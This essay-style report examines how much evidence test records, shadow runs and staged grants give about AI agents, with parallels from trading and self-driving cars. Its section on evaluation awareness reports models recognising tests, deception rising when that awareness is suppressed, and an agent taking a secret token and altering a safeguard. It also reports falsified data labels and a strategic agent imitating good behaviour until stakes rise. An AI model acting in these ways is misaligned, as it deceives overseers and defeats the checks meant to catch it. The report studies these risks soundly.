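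Stored cases can't show how the new version would recover from its own mistakes or how fraudsters would respond to it. The shop should therefore add hostile tests and a sandbox trial, and start the new version with a smaller grant, such as 20 refunds a day. This is a reasonable substitute for the full gate when the update stays within the same line of models and each error costs at most $50. The full gate is justified when the shop switches to a different line of models, adds a tool that can move money, or uses the agent for $450 disputes.

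The shop can also keep both versions running for a while. Sheng and Lu demonstrated a simple system that sends cases at high risk of a negative flip back to the old model. The shop could instead send every disagreement to staff. With a limit of 100 refunds a day, staff would receive about one extra case a day if the versions disagree on 1% of requests. This would catch mistakes that only one version makes, but not those that both make.

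## Could an agent behave well only while it is being judged?

It could in principle, and its clean record would then be poor evidence of how it will behave later. Language models often recognise tests, and some experiments suggest that recognising a test changes how they behave. But most of the serious errors developers have recorded look like mistakes or agents doing more than they were asked, and an agent's record is still good evidence about those.

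### The objection in Bayesian form

The limits on failure rates calculated earlier assume that an agent is equally likely to fail whether or not anyone is judging it. Suppose the refund agent has a goal the shop doesn't share, such as paying an accomplice's false claims. It then has a reason to handle small refunds properly, because a clean record leads to permission for larger ones.

Bayes' rule shows how much the shop learns from n good cases:

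new odds = old odds × (1 ÷ m)^n

The odds are the probability that the agent is trustworthy divided by the probability that it is not. The imitation probability, m, is the chance that an untrustworthy agent acts like a trustworthy one in a given case. Honest mistakes don't affect the formula if both kinds of agent make them equally often.

If m is 99%, 300 good cases multiply the odds by about 20. If m is 99.9%, the same gain takes 3,000 cases. If m is 100%, the shop learns nothing from any number of good cases.

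The imitation probability can also vary from case to case. An agent might imitate perfectly on every $40 refund and not at all on $450 disputes. Even a large number of small refunds would then provide no evidence about its motives.

### Reputation as an investment

Economists have studied when someone benefits from imitating a better type. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, analysed a firm with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the firm either shares the market or fights a price war. The firm earns more than 1 if the rival stays out, 0 if they share the market and −1 if they fight.

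If everyone knows these payoffs, a rational firm never fights. In the last town, it has no later rival to deter, so it shares the market. A fight in the second-to-last town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the firm is a tough type that enjoys fighting. An ordinary firm now has a reason to fight too, because if it shared a market once, every later rival would know its type and enter. In their example, a one-in-1,000 chance of toughness is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain. If a rival entered during that period, both types would fight, so later rivals would learn nothing about the firm's type.

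An ordinary firm starts to give way sometimes only near the end, so only then is a fight evidence that the firm is tough. Even then, a firm that has just fought in the second-to-last town has only a 50% chance of being tough, and an ordinary firm always gives way in the last town. The tough firm corresponds to a trustworthy agent, and the last town to the most autonomy the agent expects to be granted.

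The result changes if the firm is impatient enough. Suppose the firm earns a in each town whose rival stays out, and values earnings in each period at ρ times the same earnings one period sooner. A fight costs 1 now and secures later earnings worth up to aρ ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is below 1 ÷ (a + 1), those earnings don't cover the cost, and an ordinary firm doesn't fight even the first rival. If a is 3, for example, this happens when ρ is below a quarter.

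In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can demonstrate reliability, so the other person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information or useful service. Sobel also describes when it is in that person's interest to "cash in" on the reputation.

### When small stakes expose a bad partner

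In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other, set the stakes together and choose whether to cooperate or betray. He studies an equilibrium in which they start with small stakes. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), he finds equilibria in which good and bad partners can be told apart quickly, unlike the outcome he obtains when partners can renegotiate.

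A simplified example shows why the pace of a staged grant matters. Suppose an untrustworthy agent can betray the shop only once, because the shop will then remove it. It can take $50 now or wait for the next grant:

value of waiting = chance of reaching the next grant × amount available there

If the next limit is $60 and the agent has a 75% chance of reaching it, waiting is worth $45 on average. The agent does better by taking the $50 now, which exposes it at a loss of only $50. If the next limit is $500, waiting is worth more if the chance of promotion is above 10%.

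A well-designed gate makes this problem worse because it promotes nearly all well-behaved agents. If the chance of promotion is 95%, the agent would betray the shop now only if the next limit were below about $52.60. A patient agent can wait, so small stakes expose only agents that are impatient or expect the shop to replace them soon, and only if the shop notices the betrayal.

These models assume that the agent has stable goals and plans over a long period. A refund agent that starts each request in a new conversation may not have access to its own record. It could still follow a simpler rule, such as behaving well whenever a case looks like a test, if it can tell tests from real cases.

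### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell tests from real use, and separates it from the tendency to think about being tested and act on that belief. It cites a 2025 benchmark that asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

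Many models also say, unprompted, that they may be in a test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how the environment would grade it in 48% of samples, and specifically about an alignment test in 14%. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of a model in one training run.

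Newer models show the same behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found explicit evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

Counting only what a model writes misses some of its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and these separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with scores above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal signals suggested the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed only unspoken awareness and 1.1% contained an explicit statement of it.

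Some testers have discounted their own results for this reason. Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model often recognised them (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* says that Apollo gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

### Recognition and changed behaviour

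A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers need to vary the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same, then compare the results.

Anthropic inhibited the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. Deceptive behaviour increased, more than it had in recent earlier models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though suppressing part of a model's internal activity may also affect other things. In March 2026 OpenAI said that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

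OpenAI's system card for Astra tries to make the distinction from the model's written reasoning. It calls any reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring "metagaming", and uses "oversight gaming" only when the model appears to act on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test's meaning. A second model makes this judgement from the text, and OpenAI acknowledges that the judgement does not establish causation.

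OpenAI planted an unauthorised shortcut in very difficult cybersecurity exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the set-up was contrived and that Astra probably recognised it, since it reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI says that most of this reasoning concerned whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model could suspect that a task was impossible without recognising the shortcut as bait, so Astra's result is some evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but not strong evidence.

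Agents can also behave worse when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it recognised the simulation, the test overstates how dangerous it would be in a real environment.

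However, an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can cause real harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Claude models accessed three organisations' real systems during security exercises after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment with live internet access. A refund agent that mistakes live service for a rehearsal could become careless with real money.

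### Tests built from real conversations

Shadow runs on real inputs remove many of the signs of a test. A real refund request, for example, doesn't contain an exam-style question or a suspiciously neat moral dilemma. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured the difference with GPT-5.2 by comparing real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations and traditional tests. Separate copies of the model then looked for signs that it was aware of being tested.

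| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A detector, asked directly, called it a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model reasoned that someone was testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The model reasoned about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 61.9% to 76.0% |

All three rates for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real conversations. The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real traffic mainly involved users informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

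Replays also predicted behaviour better than a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. For the kinds of prohibited content that both methods covered and whose rates changed by at least half, replays predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. In a retrospective check, an automated audit of the replays would have found calculator hacking before release. Outside researchers can use public conversations instead, but predictions from one such collection were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data.

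Such behavior could make the refund agent's record much weaker evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose an untrustworthy agent behaves perfectly in cases it thinks are tests and misbehaves in 0.1% of the others. The table shows how strongly 3,000 good cases would then support trusting the agent.

| Share of cases the agent takes for tests | Odds of trustworthiness multiply by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 5.38%, as with real conversations | 17 |
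| 14%, the highest rate consistent with the replay results | 13 |
| 98.9%, as with traditional tests | 1.03 |

Realistic inputs can't solve the problem of an agent that waits for higher stakes before misbehaving. If it plans to misbehave only on $450 disputes, it will handle $40 refunds properly even if it believes every one is real. Its imitation probability on those refunds is still 1, so the shop learns nothing about its motives from them.

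### What could give a shadow run away

The agent's surroundings can reveal a test even when the inputs are real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's own work with Claude Code to distinguish between suspicion of a test caused by the task and suspicion caused by the environment. A strange request that makes a model suspect a test will also do so in live use, so the test remains representative. Suspicion caused by a strange test environment disappears when the agent goes live, so the agent may then behave differently.

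In the refund shop, the stand-in payment tool might reply instantly and never fail, which could reveal to the agent that the run is a trial. Old dates, missing photographs or a prompt that mentions a trial could also reveal this. In a longer dispute, the customer would reply to the staff's decision instead of the agent's. Propose-only operation is harder to disguise, because a payment that waits for approval suggests that somebody is checking it.

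OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks for Astra shows that the problem remains. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of the gap between Astra's replays and the original traffic may come from Astra itself, since several other models produced that traffic. In a separate check, a judge compared each replay with the real version and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

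That result is encouraging but does not rule out rare misconduct. The judge was right 57.4% of the time. Even if no detector could do better, the rates of misconduct in replays and in real use could still differ by up to about 15 percentage points (2 × 57.4 − 100). Ruling out misconduct in 0.1% of cases would require replays that match real use much more closely.

The shop can at least compare how often the agent's reasoning mentions tests in shadow mode and in live service. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam mentioned tests about as often in most safety evaluations as in deployment. The exception was a set of attempts to talk the model out of its rules, where it sometimes pointed out what the user was doing. If the refund agent mentions tests in 5% of shadow cases and 0.1% of live ones, the shop should fix the shadow environment and repeat the run. Similar rates would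 be weaker evidence than a gap like this, because an agent can recognize a test without mentioning it.

### Mistakes and excess initiative

Most of the failures that developers have recorded are quite unlike the behaviour of the strategic agent in the reputation models. OpenAI says that misaligned behaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish the task and from reading the user's instructions too permissively. In the replay of coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 of Astra's actions and 73 of Sol's as ones a reasonable user would strongly object to. They put none of either model's actions at the highest severity level, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

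In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user asked for emergency changes to a live system, and Astra altered a safeguard that blocked them. Both actions were unauthorised but served the user's request. An agent that oversteps in this way has no reason to wait until a later stage to do so, so its errors should appear in a realistic shadow run.

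Comparisons between models also seem to hold when evaluators partly account for the models' awareness of being tested. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The monitors judged intent partly from the models' written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues caution that this method of detecting deception often depends on transparent reasoning. Some recorded errors also look less like honest mistakes. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and repeated the false claims in answer to some follow-up questions. Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misconduct weak evidence either way, given the model's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

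Mistakes can be serious too. Anthropic had assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". It raised that to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

A clean record can therefore remove most of an operator's doubt about an agent without reducing the chance that it is a patient imitator. Suppose the refund shop starts with an 80% chance that its agent is reliable, a 19% chance that it is careless and fails 0.5% of cases, and a 1% chance that it is a patient imitator. After 3,000 clean cases, the chance that it is careless is almost zero and the chance that it is reliable is 98.8%. The chance that it is an imitator has risen slightly, to 1.2%, because an imitator would also have produced a clean record.

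That remaining doubt costs more as the shop grants the agent more autonomy. Under the first grant, an agent that turned bad could cost the shop $10,000 in the two days before staff stopped it, so a 1.2% chance of this adds about $120 to the expected loss. Under wide autonomy, two days of $500 requests could cost about $333,000, so the same chance adds about $4,100. More good cases of the same kind would not reduce either figure, but a lower limit or faster detection would reduce both.

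## What does automated trading show about testing before real money is at risk?

In automated trading, excellent results on past data can mean very little when a firm has tried many strategies and kept the best one. Testing on live prices is better, but some costs and faults appear only when real orders reach the market. Firms and regulators have responded with small first trades and automatic limits that still work if the tests missed something.

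### From backtest to full size

A trading firm can test a new program in four stages. In a backtest, the program trades on past prices. In paper trading, it makes simulated trades on live prices. The firm then lets it trade small amounts of real money, and finally the full amount.

| Stage in trading | Nearest equivalent for an agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest on past prices | Replay of stored cases | Market conditions that the records don't contain, and the effect of the firm's own orders |
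| Paper trading on live prices | Shadow mode | Whether real orders would go through, and how they would move the price |
| Small real positions | Bounded grant | The effect of full-sized orders |
| Full size | Wide autonomy | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

Paper trading reveals more than the refund shop's shadow run. If a program would have bought a share at $100 and the price is $102 an hour later, the firm knows roughly what the trade would have earned. The shop has no similar record of what would have happened if it had refused a refund that its staff approved.

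The firm's estimate still depends on how it assumes its orders would be carried out, because a real order may go through only in part or at a worse price. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) reports that many studies of language-model traders assume every order goes through completely at the closing price, without discussing that choice.

### Overfitting by selection

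A firm can produce hundreds of strategies by varying a single idea. *Finance Is Not Excused* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2021) describes a rule that buys shares on one fixed day of the month and sells them on another. The choice of days alone gives 435 versions. A firm that tests them all on the same past prices and keeps the best will probably pick one that did well by luck. Researchers call this backtest overfitting.

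Firms often compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will be above or below zero by chance. Bailey and López de Prado give a formula for the best result to expect from many worthless strategies:

E ≈ (1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/K) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(K × e))

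- E is the expected best result, in standard deviations above zero.
- K is the number of independent strategies tried.
- Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.
- γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718.

An annual Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √T. The table gives the expected best ratio when every strategy is worthless.

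| Strategies tried | One year of data | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

The middle row matches a warning in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) that a firm with five years of daily data should try no more than 45 variations. If it tries more, the best one is likely to have a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 by luck alone. The researchers also built a program that searches for the best trading rule on randomly generated prices, where any rule's success is due to luck. In their example, the winning rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used to choose it and −0.18 on new ones.

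Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that raises the standard as the number of trials grows. For returns that follow a normal distribution, it is approximately:

confidence ≈ Φ[(S − S₀) × √T]

- S is the measured annual Sharpe ratio of the chosen strategy.
- S₀ is the ratio to expect from the best of K worthless strategies.
- T is the number of years of data.
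- Φ converts the result into a probability, using the normal distribution.

Suppose a strategy has a ratio of 1.5 over five years. If the firm tried only that strategy, S₀ is zero and the confidence that its returns reflect some skill is above 99.9%. If it was the best of 45 the firm tried, S₀ is 1 and the confidence falls to about 87%. The full version also adjusts for returns that include occasional large losses.

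Bailey and López de Prado say that three independent trials are enough to bring confidence in a Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years below 95%. Under the simplified formula, it takes about nine trials if the strategies differ only by luck. The full calculation uses the actual spread of results across trials, and a wider spread increases the correction.

Nobody can apply the correction without knowing how many strategies the firm tried. Analysts rarely report that number, according to *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014). Reserving some data for testing doesn't solve the problem either if the firm tries one strategy after another on it until one passes.

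Bailey and López de Prado cite a study of exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) launched in the United States between 1993 and 2014. The funds' strategies had beaten the market by an average of about 5% a year in backtests, but their average advantage after launch was about zero.

### Quantopian's 888 algorithms

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 trading algorithms that members of the public had written and tested on Quantopian's website. Each algorithm had at least six months of market data from after its author had finished it. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the ratio over the later period. The more often an author had backtested an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest, as the theory of overfitting predicts.

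The weak relationship is partly due to noise in the later results. Over six months, luck alone gives a Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.7, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only about 20% of the variation in six-month results, and the backtests explained far less.

The size of an algorithm's price swings and its largest loss in a backtest predicted its later performance better than its Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that combined many backtest features explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms it was not trained on. A backtest can therefore provide useful information about risk even if it predicts profit poorly.

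The later results came from simulation too, so the study measures overfitting but not the cost of placing real orders.

### Market impact

A large order to buy shares pushes up the price the buyer pays, an effect traders call market impact. Paper trading can't show this effect because it sends no orders to the market. Market impact resembles performative prediction, in which acting on a forecast changes the outcome it predicted.

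Researchers have found that impact grows with the square root of an order's size:

I = c × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

- I is the average price movement by the time the order is complete.
- σ is the share's daily volatility, or how much its price typically moves in a day.
- Q is the size of the order.
- V is the total number of shares traded that day.
- c is a constant, which is usually between 0.5 and 1.

Sato and Kanazawa's *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) tested the rule on eight years of orders from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The exponent, estimated separately for 2,299 sets of stock data, averaged 0.489. An exact square root would be 0.5. The average value of c was 0.842.

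An order for 1% of a day's volume in a share with 2% daily volatility is expected to move the price by 0.842 × 2% × √0.01, or about 0.17%. The constant, 0.842, may be lower for some shares. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) estimated it at 0.69 for Apple, or 0.34 after correcting for a known bias, which would make the impact 0.14% or 0.07%.

If the price rises along the same curve as the order proceeds, the buyer pays on average two-thirds of the final movement. With a final movement of 0.17%, a $500,000 order costs about $560 extra. Selling the shares later costs a similar amount, if the price has recovered in the meantime. The table applies this to a hypothetical strategy that earns 0.30% per trade on paper.

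| Order as a share of daily volume | Price impact | Cost of buying and selling | Profit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.23% |
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| 4% | 0.34% | 0.45% | −0.15% |

A firm that tried this strategy with small orders would keep about three-quarters of the paper profit and might reasonably decide to expand. With orders 40 times as large, the average trade would lose money. Like paper trading, a trial with small real positions can therefore overstate how profitable a strategy would be at full size.

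Measuring the impact directly is slow because the share's price also moves for other reasons. If each order for 1% of volume takes a day, a firm would need about 570 orders to clearly distinguish an average impact of 0.17% from daily price movements of 2%. The firm can instead use the square-root rule to predict costs at full size.

This reasoning assumes that orders move the price. Traders might instead buy when good news is about to raise the price, in which case a paper trader would face the same movement. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence from Tokyo that the movement comes largely from the trades themselves.

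### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software installation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

A New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders opened that day. To prepare for it, Knight had to put new code on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and never retested Power Peg.

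From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

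Knight's software sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", starting about 90 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had no automatic control that stopped orders when the whole firm's exposure passed a set amount. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the order router. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning. At the average rate it built those positions, it would have passed the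 $2 million limit in about one second.

### Which stage could have caught the fault?

A backtest would have missed the fault, because the strategy was not the problem. Paper trading in a separate test system would probably have missed it too, since the engineers would have installed the correct code there. To find the fault, Knight would have had to test the eight servers it was about to use.

The staged installation gave little protection. Knight installed the new code gradually, but customers couldn't send the new kind of order until 1 August, so several days without problems on the first servers were no evidence of how the servers would handle those orders. Knight then opened all eight servers to them on the same morning.

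A few small pilot orders could have revealed the fault if at least one had reached the eighth server. If the router had assigned orders at random, each pilot order would have had a one-in-eight chance of reaching it, and Knight would have needed 23 orders for a 95% chance. Sending one order through each server would have been quicker. Each pilot would also have needed a hard limit, because the faulty code made an average of almost 19,000 trades for each customer order.

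The SEC's order points to simpler remedies. A second technician could have noticed the missing code, and staff could have investigated the e-mails. An enforced capital limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately, though it would not have prevented the fault. At the same proportion, the loss on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

An earlier incident had shown that a test can cause losses. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster drill with test data, and it lost nearly $7.5 million when one trading desk mistakenly kept using that data after the market opened on Monday. Knight then fixed that problem without reviewing whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

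### What the rules require

The SEC's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that are abnormally large, wrongly priced or apparently duplicated. Brokers must control these safeguards themselves and review them every year, and their chief executives must certify that the safeguards comply with the rule.

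The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the failure. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

European law adds a requirement for controlled deployment. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm, on:

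- the number of financial instruments it trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the size of its positions
- the number of trading venues it uses.

The regulation's preamble describes these limits as cautious and calls for closer monitoring. It applies them even to algorithms that have already succeeded on another venue, much as the refund shop gives each action class its own gate. Article 8 requires limits but doesn't state how many successful trades justify widening them, so each firm decides that for itself.

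Other articles require safeguards in case testing fails. A firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. To limit the kind of runaway repetition that ruined Knight, the trading system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person restarts it.

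The regulation exempts some algorithms from its testing requirements if they only suggest trades and a person places the orders manually. The exemption treats human involvement as a safeguard, as propose-only operation does. It would be risky if traders approved suggestions as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

### How firms apply the rules

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial markets, examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It found that firms introduced algorithms slowly and in phases, and that good practice included small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many firms reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one when they moved it to a new market. All ten had adequate controls that checked orders before they reached the market.

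Testing was less consistent. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions, and some firms had no formal written procedure for deployment. The FCA required two firms to attest that they would make improvements (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). The review is good evidence that staged deployment is practical and common among trading firms. It doesn't compare losses at firms with stronger and weaker procedures, so it can't show how much harm the stages prevent.

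### Language-model traders

Backtests are even less reliable for language models, because a model may have learned during training how prices moved in the test period. A backtest can also give the agent news too early. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes how a test that matches news to prices by date can let the agent trade on an evening announcement at that afternoon's closing price.

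Live tests remove both problems. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), language-model agents traded profitably on live stock and cryptocurrency prices, and often did better than buying and holding the same assets. No model or agent was consistently best. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models on live data over 50 days and found that high scores on ordinary language-model tests did not translate into good trading.

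These periods are too short to separate skill from luck. If 21 independent traders had no skill, the best of them would still have, on average, an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 4.3 after 50 trading days. Real models often make similar trades, which would lower this figure, but a leaderboard's winner may still have been lucky.

Profit can also come from taking risk in a rising market. Analysts separate the two sources with a simple equation:

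return = alpha + beta × market return

Beta measures how strongly an agent's investments move with the market, and alpha is the part of its return that this movement doesn't explain. If the market rises 10%, an agent with a beta of 1.2 and no skill earns 12%. It beats the market, but it would also lose more than the market in a fall. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* cites a test on Chinese stocks in which most of the agents' earnings came from exposure to the market and to particular types of share.

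*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) examines 18 studies and argues that a reported return matters only if it holds up after accounting for risk, transaction costs and practical constraints. The live benchmarks are evidence that language models can trade without access to future data, but weak evidence that they have lasting skill. A better test would follow fixed versions of many agents from backtest into live trading for several years, as Quantopian did with simpler programs for six months or more.

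### How far the comparison holds

The refund shop faces the same selection problem when it picks the best of many versions of its agent. To correct for luck, it must either retest the chosen version on new requests or have recorded how many versions it tried.

The lessons about limits and installation also carry over well, because Knight's failure had little to do with the quality of its trading decisions. The refund shop could make the same kind of mistake by updating only seven of its eight servers. It can send a small test refund through each server and have the payment system enforce the daily limit whatever the agent does.

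Market impact is a looser comparison. A trader can use the square-root rule to estimate the cost of large orders from small ones. The shop has no such rule for predicting how many fraudsters will appear when it raises its limit from $50 to $500, and fraudsters adapt deliberately. Success at the $50 limit is therefore weaker evidence about the $500 limit than a small trade is about a large one.

Trading's fast feedback helps mainly with finding faults, while skill takes much longer to establish. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 2.7 years of results before its expected record is strong enough for 95% confidence in its skill, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 11 years. The refund shop may be able to show a low error rate sooner, because it handles thousands of cases a month and auditors can judge many of them individually.

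The shop is less able than Knight to notice losses quickly. Knight could in principle calculate its position every second and use market prices to value every mistaken trade. The shop may have to wait 60 days for banks to report disputed payments, and it has no market price for a wrongful refusal.

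## What do self-driving cars show about moving from supervised to driverless operation?

Self-driving cars show that good results under supervision can justify a small driverless trial, but can't establish that a car is as safe as a human driver. It takes millions of driverless miles to gather evidence about injuries, and hundreds of millions to gather evidence about deaths. Waymo, Cruise and Tesla have all run cars without a human driver, but the amount of evidence about their results varies widely.

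### Shadow mode at Tesla

In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that new cars would run Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, in "shadow mode". According to Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, the software would log each moment when it would have acted and compare that with what the driver did, without controlling the car. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reports Musk saying that year that the software watches and learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off.

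Some disagreements between the driver and the silent software are more informative than others.

| What the driver did | What the software would have done | What the log suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Drove on safely | Brake hard | Probably a false alarm |
| Braked hard | Drive on | A missed hazard, or an overcautious driver |
| Crashed | Brake one second earlier | The software might have prevented the crash |
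| Turned left safely | Wait for a larger gap | Nothing about how waiting would have ended |

Engineers can use physics to estimate the result in the third row. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 13 metres in a second, roughly its stopping distance under hard braking. Braking a second earlier could therefore have avoided the crash, if everyone else on the road had behaved as they did. In the fourth row, other drivers would have reacted to the waiting car, but an open-loop test can't show how.

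Shadow mode works better for predictions about other vehicles. *Sure about that?*, a post on a Tesla owners' forum, gives the example of software that predicts whether a car in the next lane will cut in. Engineers can soon check the prediction against what the car does, which the silent software doesn't influence. If the software made 10 million predictions and 85% were right, engineers would have 1.5 million errors to study. The post is unofficial, and its author notes that this use differs from the one Musk described.

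Tesla also uses silent software to find training data. According to a summary of a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's AI work, in the machine learning newsletter Dynamically Typed, engineers had written 221 triggers that told cars to save a scene. They refined the triggers after observing the silent software's predictions. Triggers collect rare and difficult scenes efficiently, but these scenes are not a random sample of driving, so the error rate among them can't be used to estimate how often the software would fail on an ordinary trip.

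### Safety drivers and disengagements

In the next stage, the software drives and a trained employee sits in the driver's seat. This is the closest equivalent to propose-only operation, but the employee can only interrupt the software, not approve each action in advance, because a car adjusts its steering and speed many times a second.

Having a safety driver in a self-driving car doesn't guarantee that anyone is supervising it, because the job is hard to do well for hours at a time. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators concluded that the driver's failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and criticised Uber's weak oversight of its drivers.

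A disengagement occurs when the driver takes control because of a technical failure or a safety concern. California has required companies to report disengagements since 2014. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the latest figures in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), and cautioned that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

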